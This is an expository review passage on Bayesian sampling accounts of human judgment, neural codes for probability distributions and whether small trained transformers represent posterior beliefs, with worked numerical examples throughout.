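In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reviews the results for seven kinds of quantity, including film running times and the reigns of pharaohs. The median answer was close to the median of the exact posterior, calculated from real-world data. Individual answers were about as spread out as the posterior itself, as if each person had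 drawn one value from it. If each person had worked out the posterior and reported its median, everyone would have given about the same answer.

The spread could also come from differences in experience. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out that the match with the exact posterior holds for averages over many people. In their simple model, each person has access to only a small sample, and two instances per person were enough to fit the data. On this account, someone who remembers two cakes bases their answer on those two, and the full distribution is represented only across the whole group.

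In a second study, participants learned to sort objects into two categories from examples, then each classified seven test items. Noah Goodman and colleagues compared their answers with the predictions of a model that considers every logical rule for sorting the objects and weights each rule by its posterior probability. The model predicted the share of participants who put each item in each category almost perfectly, but it poorly predicted individual participants' answers across all seven items.

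Suppose one rule has probability 0.6, another has probability 0.4, and they disagree about two items. If people answered each item separately, in proportion to these probabilities, 48% would follow different rules on the two items. If each person picked one rule and kept to it, nobody would. The answers of more than 100 participants looked like the second case. Each person seemed to use one rule or a few, and people chose likelier rules more often.

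### Two guesses from one person

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) looked for evidence that a single person's guesses behave like samples. They asked people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess either straight away or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment on Belgian psychology students with preregistered methods and analysis. The table gives the average squared errors.

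| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The squared error of an average can never exceed the mean of the two guesses' squared errors, so averaging is guaranteed to do at least as well as the typical guess. But the average also beat the first guess in all four groups, even though the second guess was worse than the first. The first guess therefore did not use everything these people knew.

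If the errors of the two guesses were independent and centred on zero, averaging would halve the squared error. The actual gain was much smaller, because a person's two errors tend to go in the same direction. We can calculate the share of error common to both guesses from the table by dividing the average product of the two errors by the average squared error. In Vul and Pashler's experiment this share was 70% for immediate second guesses and 55% after three weeks. In the replication it was 80% and 69%. Sampling can account for a shared error, since every sample comes from the same distribution, which may be centred in the wrong place.

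Vul and Pashler took the larger gain after three weeks as a sign that the delay made the two guesses more independent. The replication gives mixed support. Averaging reduced error relative to the first guess by 48 points in the immediate group and 50 in the delayed group. Relative to the second guess, it reduced error by 73 points in the immediate group and 121 in the delayed group.

The experiment rules out that people look up one stored answer each time, but they were told to give a different guess, so some variation was inevitable. Someone who stores a single best guess and adds a random error whenever they report it would also benefit from averaging their guesses.

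### Why a few samples might be enough

Vul and colleagues argue that using very few samples can be a sensible strategy. Suppose there are two options, and the posterior gives the better one a probability p of being correct. An exact agent chooses it and is right with probability p. Another agent draws k samples and follows the majority. If q is the probability that the majority favours the better option, this agent is right with probability

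qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

When p is 0.7, the agent is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three and 63% with five, compared with 70% for the exact agent. Averaged over all values of p from 0.5 to 1, the agent is right 66.7% of the time with one sample, 70% with three and 71.4% with five, compared with 75% for the exact agent. A random guess is right half the time, so on average one sample gives two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Estimating p takes many more samples. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that "moral certainty" about such a probability would take more than 25,000.

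Drawing samples also takes time. Suppose a correct choice earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, drawing a sample takes one unit of time and acting takes five. An agent that draws one sample earns 0.33 per decision on average in six units of time, or 0.056 per unit. An agent that draws three earns 0.40 per decision but takes eight units, so it earns only 0.050 per unit. Vul and colleagues calculate that one sample is the best number whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. If errors carry no penalty and acting takes less than twice as long as drawing a sample, the best choice is to guess without sampling. The best number also remained very low for agents that could stop sampling once the evidence was clear enough.

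These calculations depend on the payoffs. With one sample, the corridor robot lost money on average, because a mistake cost more than a correct choice earned. The calculations also assume that each sample comes from the correct posterior, and drawing such samples may take more computation than any other step.

### Biases that sampling could produce

People often make mistakes with explicit probabilities, which is a problem for the view that the brain computes with them. Sanborn and Chater (2016) propose in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* that the brain draws samples instead of representing or calculating probabilities, and that people make these errors because the samples are few.

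Jian-Qiao Zhu, Sanborn and Chater turned this proposal into a model of probability judgments in 2020, called the Bayesian sampler. A person recalls or imagines n instances, and the event happens in s of them. The obvious estimate is s/n, but it is too extreme when n is small. An event with probability 0.05 fails to appear in five samples 77% of the time, so people would usually judge it impossible. In the model, people correct for this with a prior that treats high and low probabilities alike. The estimate becomes

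(s + β) / (n + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. With β = 1, five samples without the event give an estimate of 1/7, or 0.14. If all probabilities are equally common, this correction cuts the average squared error from 0.033 to 0.024.

The correction also produces two well-known biases. People appear too cautious about extreme probabilities, because their estimates average 0.18 for an event with probability 0.05 and 0.82 for one with probability 0.95. The model can also produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than B alone. Suppose B has probability 0.10 and "A and B" has probability 0.08. If a person draws ten samples for B but only five for the more complicated event, the estimates average 0.17 for B and 0.20 for "A and B".

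Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already explained these biases with a model in which people sometimes misread the instances they recall. Their model and the Bayesian sampler make the same average predictions for single events and conjunctions but differ on conditional probabilities. In two experiments summarised by the University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project, which Sanborn and Chater work on, the Bayesian sampler fitted average judgments better. Which model best fitted the full range of answers depended on the assumed number of samples.

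Sampling models also predict how much a person's answers should vary when a question is repeated. The variance of a proportion from n samples is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when p is one half and falls towards zero at the extremes. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* uses this relationship to infer the number of samples from the variance of repeated judgments. Without a prior, for example, a standard deviation of 0.16 for an even chance would imply about ten samples. The paper reports that people's judgments follow the predicted pattern and are consistent with a small number of samples adjusted by a prior.

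All of these models treat the samples as independent, but in experiments where people made many judgments in a row, each answer depended on several earlier answers as well as the latest one. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that people move step by step through the possibilities, like the Markov chains described earlier, with each sample close to the one before. The same samples determine a person's estimate, choice and confidence, and because each step takes time, the number of samples determines how long the answer takes. The model aims to explain all these measures, and the dependence between trials, with one process.

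Other experiments from the Warwick group support the idea that people sample step by step. When people learned a spatial arrangement of syllables and then tried to produce random sequences from it, they tended to move to neighbouring syllables. A model of local sampling explained the sequences better than one in which people follow learned habits. The group has since extended the work to choices between gambles. In 2026, Jake Spicer and colleagues reported that when people generated possible outcomes of risky options, their sampling was biased and successive outcomes were dependent. In *Mental Sampling in Preferential Choice*, a model based on the autocorrelated sampler matches people's choices well, but not as well as the leading models.

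Some of these errors could also come from a parametric summary. If a chain of samples stays near one of a posterior's several peaks, a person will neglect the other possibilities until someone mentions them. A single bell curve fitted to one peak would lead to the same neglect. Haefner and colleagues note that a model in which the brain draws samples predicted that people give too much weight to early evidence in a trial, but that a later model with a parametric summary predicted the same bias.

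### How much information reaches a perceptual decision?

Rahnev (2017), in *The case against full probability distributions in perceptual decision making*, asks what information is available when a person decides what they have seen. He describes five possibilities, which we can illustrate with a person judging the direction of a moving bar:

| What reaches the decision | Example |
|---|---|
| A single point estimate | 70° |
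| Point estimates of several quantities | 70°, the time taken to decide, and how attentive the observer was |
| A point estimate and the strength of the evidence for it | 70°, and how active the neurons tuned to 70° were |
| A partial distribution | 70° ± 30° |
| A full distribution | A probability for every direction |

Rahnev concludes that the evidence rules out only the possibility that people represent just a single best guess. An observer who had only a best guess, such as 70°, would not know how reliable it was, but people's decisions take reliability into account.

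He says that researchers who favour full distributions rely on two findings. One is that people combine cues almost optimally. Suppose sight suggests that a block is 10 centimetres wide, with a variance of 1, and touch suggests 12 centimetres, with a variance of 4. The best estimate gives sight 80% of the weight and touch 20%, for a result of 10.4 centimetres. This calculation needs only an estimate and a variance for each cue, so a partial distribution is enough. The other is that expectations bias perception, which also doesn't require a full distribution.

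Rahnev's argument is about the decision stage. Neurons in the visual cortex could carry enough information for a full distribution even if the brain areas that make the decision receive only part of it. He also points out that a single sample is a point estimate, and that a few samples represent the distribution poorly. The studies by Vul and colleagues therefore don't support full distributions at the decision stage either. However, the finding that people take reliability into account counts against a strict one-sample account of perception, unless people have some other indication of reliability, such as the time taken to decide.

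Most perceptual experiments offer only two options, which makes the five possibilities hard to distinguish. Yeon and Rahnev (2020) therefore used more. In one experiment, people briefly saw a group of circles in four colours and judged which colour was most common. On some trials they chose among all four colours, and on others they learned after the circles had disappeared that only two colours were possible answers.

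Suppose that after seeing the display, a person's posterior is 0.4 for red, 0.3 for blue, 0.2 for green and 0.1 for yellow. If all four colours are offered as answers, the person answers "red" and is right 40% of the time, whether they kept the whole distribution or only "red". If the options are blue and yellow, a person with the full distribution chooses blue and is right 75% of the time, while a person who kept only "red" has to guess. Averaged over trials in which the two options are the correct colour and one other chosen at random, keeping the full distribution gives 67% correct answers and keeping only the most probable colour gives 60%.

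Yeon and Rahnev ran four experiments in which people chose among several alternatives. In all four, people performed worse than they could have with a full distribution, and most of the sensory information was lost before the decision. These results support the idea that people use a limited representation when choosing among unordered options, such as colours. They do not show whether a person keeps a mean and a variance for a continuous quantity, or what the sensory neurons represent.

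### Population codes for parameters

Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Many neurons in the visual cortex fire most for one preferred value of a feature, such as one orientation of a line, and less for values further away. A neuron's tuning curve plots its average response against the value of the feature. Researchers have proposed three main ways the activity of a group of such neurons could represent a posterior.

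In a probabilistic population code, the natural parameters of the distribution are linear functions of the activity. If r is the list of the neurons' activities, the distribution is

q(z) ∝ exp(T(z) · M r)

where T(z) is the list of sufficient statistics and M is a fixed table of weights. Each extra spike therefore adds a fixed amount to the log probability of every value of z.

*Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes* (Zemel, Dayan and Pouget, 1998) works out a simple case. The neurons fire independently with Poisson spike counts, and their tuning curves are bell curves of width σ, centered on preferred values that evenly cover the range. With a flat prior, the posterior given the spikes is also a bell curve. Its mean is the average of the preferred values, weighted by spike counts, and its variance is σ² divided by the total number of spikes.

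For example, suppose σ is 20° and three neurons that prefer 0°, 20° and 40° fire 2, 5 and 3 spikes. The posterior has a mean of 22° and a variance of 40. On a second, independent glance, the neurons fire 1, 2 and 2 spikes, giving a mean of 24° and a variance of 80. Adding the spikes from both glances gives 3, 7 and 5, for a mean of 22.7° and a variance of 26.7. Combining the two glances with Bayes' rule gives the same answer. In this code, neurons can combine independent evidence by adding up spikes, and more spikes mean more certainty.

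The simple version is limited because its posterior always has a single peak and, after even one spike, can't be wider than a tuning curve. Zemel and colleagues give the example of a rat that is unsure which of two places it is in. Neurons in the hippocampus called place cells each fire when the animal is in a particular place. If the cells for positions 0 and 100 centimetres were equally active, the simple version would put the rat at 50 centimetres with high confidence.

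A larger set of sufficient statistics would allow distributions of other shapes, and Haefner and colleagues reject the criticism that these codes apply only to simple tasks. But Savin and Deneve, in *Spatio-temporal Representations of Uncertainty in Spiking Neural Networks*, point out that the network must either restrict the kinds of distribution it can represent or grow exponentially with the number of variables. Averaging out a variable is also difficult because neurons must multiply pairs of activities and divide by a measure of total activity, though real neural circuits appear able to do both.

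### Population codes for averages

Zemel and colleagues proposed a code that can represent the rat's uncertainty between two places. Researchers have since developed it into what they call distributed distributional codes. A neuron's firing rate is the average of its tuning function over the posterior:

rᵢ = ∫ φᵢ(z) p(z | o) dz

where φᵢ(z) is the rate at which neuron i would fire if the animal were certain of the value z, and o is the observation. Suppose three place cells prefer positions 0, 50 and 100 centimetres, with tuning curves of width 20 centimetres and a highest rate of 10 spikes per second. If the rat is sure it is at 50 centimetres, the rates are 0.4, 10 and 0.4. If it is equally likely to be at 0 or at 100, the rates are 5, 0.4 and 5.

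These rates are mean parameters of the distribution, so a later neuron can calculate an average directly. If the reward at each position is a weighted sum of the tuning functions, the expected reward is the same weighted sum of the firing rates. Averaging out a variable is also a linear operation. Combining two pieces of evidence is harder, because it requires products of firing rates and a normalising factor that is difficult to compute.

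The rates do not always determine a single distribution, because several distributions may have the same averages and noise can produce rates that fit none. A common choice is the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit, which belongs to an exponential family. With this choice, the two codes can in principle represent the same distributions, though converting from one to the other can take a lot of computation.

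Haefner and colleagues suggest that the brain may use both codes. In variational inference with a factorised approximation, updating one variable's natural parameters requires averages over another variable. One group of neurons could represent these averages and send them to a second group whose activity represents natural parameters.

### Codes that sample

In a neural sampling code, the pattern of activity at each moment corresponds to one possible value of the hidden variables. If r⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activity at moment k, the sample is z⁽ᵏ⁾ = M r⁽ᵏ⁾, and over n moments the distribution is

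q(z) = (1/n) Σₖ δ(z − M r⁽ᵏ⁾)

δ stands for a distribution with all its probability at one point, and each of the n samples gets 1/n of the probability. In most versions, each neuron corresponds to one hidden variable. The sample might be the neuron's firing rate, the presence or absence of a spike, or its membrane potential (the voltage across the cell's surface).

In a sampling code, a later circuit can average out any variable by ignoring the neurons that represent it. The code also captures dependence between variables, because neurons that represent correlated variables vary together. Savin and Deneve add that the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The main drawback is that samples take time to collect. A circuit that produced an independent sample every 20 milliseconds would have only ten after a fifth of a second.

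Savin and Deneve designed a network that reduces this delay by running several chains of samples at once. Each neuron contributes to all of the chains, and a weighted sum of the spikes recovers each chain. In a simulation with a two-dimensional bell curve, five chains needed a fifth of the time to cover the distribution about as well as one chain did. The simulated neurons had bell-shaped tuning curves and variable spike counts like those of real neurons. The network needs more neurons or more spikes to run more chains.

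| | Probabilistic population code | Distributed distributional code | Neural sampling code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activity represents | Natural parameters | Averages of tuning functions | One possible value at a time |
| Easy | Combining independent evidence | Averaging out variables, expected values | Averaging out variables, representing correlations |
| Difficult | Averaging out variables | Combining evidence | Representing a distribution quickly |
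| Effect of greater uncertainty | Less total activity | More neurons active at once | More variation over time |

### Activity in the dark

Neurons in the visual cortex stay active even in complete darkness, and sampling codes offer an explanation. If darkness provides no evidence, the posterior equals the prior, so the neurons should produce samples from the prior. If the observer's model is right, the posterior during ordinary vision must also equal the prior when averaged over all the evidence the observer receives. In the corridor, for example, cell 2 had a prior probability of 0.12. Its posterior is 0.40 after "door", which happens 24% of the time, and 0.032 after "no door". The weighted average is again 0.12.

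A sampling code therefore predicts that each pattern of activity should occur about as often in darkness as during natural vision. Pietro Berkes and colleagues (2011) tested this with recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake ferrets of different ages. As the animals matured, activity in darkness became more similar to activity during natural scenes, and in mature animals the two were statistically indistinguishable. The growing similarity was specific to natural scenes, as we would expect if the ferrets had learned a model of their normal surroundings.

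A distributed distributional code predicts a weaker match. Its firing rates are averages over the posterior, so the average rate in darkness should equal the average rate during natural vision. The full distributions of spike patterns generally shouldn't match, because variation around the average is just noise in this code. A probabilistic population code predicts no match, because its activity is related to the logarithm of probability, and the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. Some networks that use such a code can still produce patterns in the dark that resemble those during vision, because of how their neurons interact.

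Haefner and colleagues consider this the only result in their review that may favour a particular code, because all three codes can explain the other results at least roughly. That interpretation still assumes that the animal does not treat darkness as evidence about the scene. An animal that takes darkness to mean that it is night, or that its eyes are closed, would not return to its prior over visual scenes. Later work has also linked activity in sensory areas to an animal's behaviour and surroundings, which complicates the view that spontaneous activity comes only from a visual prior.

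### Variation in membrane potential

Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture. In a sampling code, this variation should be larger when the animal is more uncertain. Gergő Orbán and colleagues (2016) tested this idea with a model in which a small patch of a natural image is a combination of local features, such as edges, multiplied by an overall contrast, with added noise. The hidden variables are the feature intensities, and the membrane potentials of V1 neurons represent samples of them.

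A version of the model with one feature illustrates the main prediction. Suppose the feature's intensity z has a prior variance of 1, and the observation is cz plus noise with variance 0.25, where c is the contrast. The posterior variance is then 1/(1 + 4c²), which is 1 at zero contrast, 0.5 at a contrast of 0.5 and 0.2 at a contrast of 1. Membrane potentials should therefore vary most without a stimulus and vary less as contrast rises. Recordings show this pattern, with a marked fall in variability when a stimulus appears. Orbán and colleagues found that their model matched how both membrane potentials and spikes in V1 change with the stimulus.

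The other two codes treat the variation as noise, so they can describe it but don't predict that it should follow the posterior's width. In many cortical areas, the variance of a neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean, which supports probabilistic population codes because they work well with such variability. But samples can also produce a variance close to the mean. If each spike represents a sample of a yes-or-no variable with probability 0.05, and the samples are independent, the variance of the count is 0.95 times its mean.

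The conclusions researchers draw also depend on which hidden variable they think the neurons represent. As contrast increases, most V1 neurons respond more strongly, but their tuning curves keep the same shape. If the neurons represent orientation itself, this result counts against sampling, which should make the curves narrower at higher contrast. If they represent the intensities of local features, as Orbán and colleagues assume, sampling should mostly make the curves taller, which matches the result. Haefner and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis of area MT that found no increase in variability when a moving stimulus was more ambiguous. This result may not count against sampling either, because MT neurons may not represent velocity itself.

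### Uncertainty that predicts choices

Edgar Walker, James Cotton and colleagues (2020) studied whether animals use the uncertainty represented in their visual cortex. They trained monkeys to sort tilted patterns into two categories with the same average orientation, one with a narrow range of tilts and one with a wide range. The best choice depends on how precisely the monkey sees the tilt.

Suppose the tilts have standard deviations of 3° in the narrow category and 15° in the wide one, and a pattern appears tilted by 8°. If the monkey's perception has an error of only 2°, a pattern from the narrow category would rarely appear tilted that far, and the wide category is more likely. If the error is 10°, a pattern from the narrow category could easily appear tilted by 8°, and the narrow category is more likely. The boundary between the two choices moves from 6.3° to 13.4°. An animal with only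 a point estimate of the tilt would have to use the same boundary in both cases.

The researchers recorded many V1 neurons at once and calculated, for each trial, how likely that activity was for every possible orientation. This curve predicted the monkeys' choices better than a point estimate of the orientation did, even among trials with the same true orientation. The natural fluctuations in neural activity therefore carried information about uncertainty that was related to the animals' decisions.

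The result is good evidence against a point estimate. It doesn't show that the monkeys used a full distribution, because the best rule in this task needs only an estimate of the tilt and a measure of its error. It also doesn't favour a particular code. Haefner and colleagues point out that fluctuations in the neurons' input change both the posterior and the choice, so any code in which activity represents a posterior will produce such a relationship. Walker and colleagues observed the neurons without altering them, so the result isn't causal evidence that the decision depended on them.

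### Three codes compared in the hippocampus

Balázs Ujfalussy and Gergő Orbán (2022) compared all three codes on the same recordings of place cells in the hippocampus of rats exploring an open area. While a rat runs, its hippocampus has a rhythm of roughly eight cycles per second, called theta. Within each cycle, the active place cells trace a short path from slightly behind the animal to some distance ahead of it. The rat knows where it has just been, but its future position is less certain, so uncertainty should grow during each cycle.

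The three codes predict different changes as uncertainty grows. In a probabilistic population code, total activity should fall. In a distributed distributional code, a wider set of place cells should be active at the same time. In a sampling code, each cycle should trace one possible path, and the paths should differ more from cycle to cycle ahead of the animal.

Ujfalussy and Orbán found no evidence that activity at any one moment represented the parameters of a distribution. The paths varied from cycle to cycle, as sampling predicts. Paths in successive cycles also tended to differ more than independent draws would, which lets a few samples cover more of the possibilities. In the autocorrelated sampler, by contrast, each sample resembles the last.

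The comparison has an advantage over the other neural studies because it only needs uncertainty to increase along the path, not a detailed model of how the rat updates its beliefs about location. It also assumes that the cells represent the animal's path, but Haefner and colleagues note that this part of the hippocampus appears to represent more than location. They consider it unclear whether the results would still favor sampling if the hidden variable were defined more broadly.

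## Do small trained networks carry the full posterior?

Neuroscientists have to guess which generative model an animal assumes. But with a small artificial network, researchers can design the process that generates the training data, calculate the exact posterior at every step and record every activation. They can then check whether the network's forecasts match the exact forecasts and whether its activations contain the posterior.

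### What the training objective determines

Most of these networks learn to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log q(y | c), where q(y | c) is the probability the network gave to the symbol y that actually followed the context c. If y follows c with true probability p(y | c), the average loss for that context is

−Σ_y p(y | c) log q(y | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

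The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the network. The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best possible network outputs exactly p(y | c). If the symbols depend on a hidden variable z, then

p(y | c) = Σ_z p(y | z, c) p(z | c)

This is the posterior predictive. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that the result holds for any type of network. The result therefore describes the ideal output but does not show that a particular network can produce it.

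In the corridor, the ideal forecast gave a second "door" reading from the same spot a probability of 0.567, for an average loss of 0.987 bits. A network that treated the MAP estimate, cell 2, as certain would forecast 0.8 and have an average loss of 1.188 bits, so training would push its forecast towards the average over all ten cells.

The argument does not show how the network computes its output. To forecast 0.567, a network needs only the total probability of the two door cells, 0.667. How that total is split between the cells matters once the robot moves, so a network that also has to predict later readings must distinguish between different splits. It could store ten probabilities or recalculate what it needs from earlier readings. A transformer can easily recalculate because it has access to every earlier symbol at each step.

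### Prediction without an explicit posterior

Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced prior-fitted networks in 2022. A program generates many artificial tables, each from a randomly chosen mechanism, and trains a transformer to predict one missing value from the rest of the table. The trained network can fill in a value in a real table without further training. By the cross-entropy argument, its forecast approximates the posterior predictive, with the distribution of artificial mechanisms as the prior. This argument does not show that the network represents an explicit posterior over mechanisms.

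An explicit calculation would weight each mechanism by how well it fits the table and average the mechanisms' forecasts using those weights. The network produces only the average. *TabMosaic* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026) describes such models as averaging over the hidden task instead of inferring it explicitly.

The difference matters if we want to predict two missing values together. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 90% or 10%, and both are equally likely. The correct forecast of heads for each of the next two tosses is 0.5. But the tosses will match with probability 0.82 because they come from the same coin, and two separate forecasts of 0.5 don't contain this information. A user can recover it by filling in the values one at a time, in some chosen order. If the user assumes the first toss is heads and adds it to the table, the new forecast for the second toss rises to 0.82.

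Kim and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model to fill in any set of missing values jointly. They prove that the joint posterior predictive of those values minimises the model's loss. On 48 real tables, the model ranked first against 20 other methods at generating rows, filling in missing values and generating rows of a given class. But it outputs possible values for the table, not a posterior over mechanisms.

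### Networks trained on squared error

Training on squared error puts less pressure on a network to represent uncertainty, because outputting the posterior mean alone is enough to minimise it. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained small networks on tasks from perception experiments, such as combining two cues. The inputs were simulated noisy neurons, which fired more when the evidence was more reliable. In tasks with a continuous answer, the only feedback was the true value. The networks came close to the best possible performance.

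Orhan and Ma tested whether the hidden layer kept information about uncertainty by freezing it and running the kind of three-cue test that Kalburge and Lengyel revisit. The combined network needs information about how reliable the first two cues were. Suppose they give a combined estimate of 10.4 centimetres with a variance of 0.8, and the third cue gives an estimate of 12.4 centimetres, also with a variance of 0.8. The best final estimate is 11.4. If the first two cues were four times as variable, their combined estimate would still be 10.4, but the best final estimate would be 12.0. A hidden layer that kept only the number 10.4 would lead to the same answer in both cases. The combined networks performed almost optimally, so the layer had kept more than the mean.

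Kalburge and Lengyel's objection applies here, since the layer may have passed on the raw cues. It applies less to Orhan and Ma's tracking task, in which a recurrent network followed a changing quantity and the right weight for each new signal depended on the uncertainty of the previous estimate. The network's recurrent activity therefore had to carry some measure of that uncertainty.

The networks encoded this information differently depending on the task. When a network converted a position from one frame of reference to another, more reliable input activated fewer hidden units but made them respond more strongly. Input strength correlated at 0.81 with the sparsity of hidden activity and only 0.09 with its average level. When a network judged whether two signals had the same source, the average level reflected the uncertainty instead. Even within one task, changing how the output layer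 read the hidden units could change whether sparsity or average activity encoded the uncertainty.

### Tests against a known posterior

Agarwal and colleagues trained networks on tasks with a new hidden variable in every sequence, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising answers. In the matching task, the hidden variable is a one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, and the sequence reveals one pair at a time. After k pairs, the next new input is equally likely to go with any of the 20 − k unused outputs. In the hidden Markov model (HMM) task, each sequence begins with the probabilities of a new HMM with five states and five symbols. To predict well, the network must do the equivalent of running the forward algorithm.

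A transformer with about 2.7 million weights produced forecasts whose entropy differed from that of the exact forecasts by an average of 0.003 bits on the matching task. On the HMM task, the difference was 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ bits for sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. Five equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2.32 bits, so the entropies match very closely.

| HMM task: average error in bits | 20 symbols | 30 symbols | 50 symbols |
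|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.029 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 1.79 |

The full transformer's error grew smoothly with sequence length and did not jump after the 20th symbol. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned a general rule for updating beliefs. The rule is not exact, because the error at 50 symbols is nearly 400 times the error at 20. The second row shows that a network can closely match the exact answer at the training length and still fail on longer sequences.

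Two different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, swapping the probabilities of cells 2 and 8 in the corridor leaves the entropy unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the forecasts and the exact distributions. On the HMM task, it was only about 10⁻⁴.

The paper says in one place that the HMM network was trained to predict the next symbol, and in another that it was trained to predict the hidden state. If the target was the hidden state, the loss directly rewarded outputting the posterior, so the result would show that a transformer can compute a posterior, but not that it forms one when trained only to predict symbols.

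The comparison also covered three other kinds of network and a recall task, in which a network sees 16 pairs of symbols and then must complete a pair from its first symbol. A Mamba network reads a sequence in order and updates a fixed-size memory, and the input controls how the memory changes. An LSTM is an older recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. The feed-forward network received all earlier symbols as one long input and had neither attention nor memory.

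| Network | Matching error (bits) | HMM error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the networks differ in which operations they can perform. The LSTM can add up evidence about something fixed, such as a matching, but cannot track a changing state or look up a stored item. Their conclusion may overstate the differences between designs. The transformer in the table has about 650 times the HMM error of the similarly sized transformer tuned for the task. Training details therefore mattered much more than the difference between the transformer and Mamba, and may also have contributed to the LSTM's failure.

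Accurate forecasts also didn't guarantee that the posterior was easy to read from a network's activations. Mamba's last-layer activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, but a linear map from these activations explained only 40% of the variation in the posterior's entropy.

### The triangle of beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained their transformer on Mess3, a three-state process that emits the symbols A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes to each of the other two with probability 0.05. State 1 then emits A with probability 0.85 and B or C with probability 0.075 each. States 2 and 3 favour B and C, respectively, with the same probabilities.

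An observer who knows these probabilities starts with a belief of one third for each state. The filter then gives:

| Symbols so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

To get the fourth row, the observer first allows for a change of state, which turns the belief after A into 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. The observer then multiplies these by the probabilities of B in each state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and normalises, which gives 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. The order of the symbols matters because the state may have changed between them.

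Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. An A moves the point, wherever it was, into a smaller triangle near the first corner, where state 1 has a probability of at least 0.37. B and C move it into similar triangles near the other two corners. The next symbol maps these three triangles into nine smaller ones, and so on. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

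Shai and colleagues' four-layer transformer had no information about the states or the triangle. Their linear map from its final residual stream to the belief states has the form

b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is the list of activations, b is the exact belief state, W is a 3 × 64 table of weights, and c is a list of three constants. The outputs of this map for every possible sequence of up to ten symbols reproduced the fractal when plotted, with an average squared error of about 0.0004.

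A linear map with this many weights might produce the right shape by chance, so they ran two checks. They fitted the map on 20% of the sequences, and it worked about as well on the other 80%. They also shuffled the belief states among the sequences, and a map fitted to the shuffled states sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

For Mess3, though, the next-symbol forecast already determines the belief. If b₁ is the probability of state 1, the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.114 + 0.659b₁, so we can calculate b₁ from the forecast. A network that predicts well must therefore have this information. The experiment shows that the network stores this information in a simple format, but it doesn't show that the network keeps more than the next prediction requires.

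A second process, RRXOR, tests for that extra information. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then repeats. An observer who has just seen a complete group of three and an observer who has just seen the first bit of a new group both give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. But only the second observer knows that the bit after that will be determined by the two before it.

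The process has 36 possible belief states, and several share the same next-bit forecast. The distances between these belief states explained 95% of the variation in the distances between their representations in the network, while the distances between next-bit forecasts explained only 31%. The network therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to its immediate prediction. A linear map could recover these distinctions only from the activations of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues attribute this to the last layer, where the network can drop the distinctions it doesn't need for the next prediction.

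A network can predict well without representing belief states linearly. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly, and in that network the belief states are not a linear function of the activations.

### How attention changes the update

The exact filter processes the symbols in order and multiplies at each step, while an attention layer processes all positions at once and adds up contributions from earlier symbols. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best belief that such a sum can give. This belief is the prior plus one correction for each earlier symbol, equal to the change in belief that the symbol would cause if it were the only one observed.

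For the sequence A, B, the correction for A is (+0.439, −0.220, −0.220), after allowing for a possible change of state since A was observed. The correction for B is (−0.258, +0.517, −0.258). Adding both to the prior gives 0.514, 0.630 and −0.145, compared with exact probabilities of 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. The sums are in the right order, but one is negative because simple addition leaves out the interaction between the two pieces of evidence.

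In trained transformers, the activations just after the first attention layer formed a fractal close to the one the formula predicts, which differs from the exact belief geometry. The feed-forward layer that follows then turned this fractal into the exact geometry. The formula also predicts that attention to a symbol falls by a constant factor with each step back, and it did in these networks. In one version of Mess3, where the state changes more often, the factor was 0.55.

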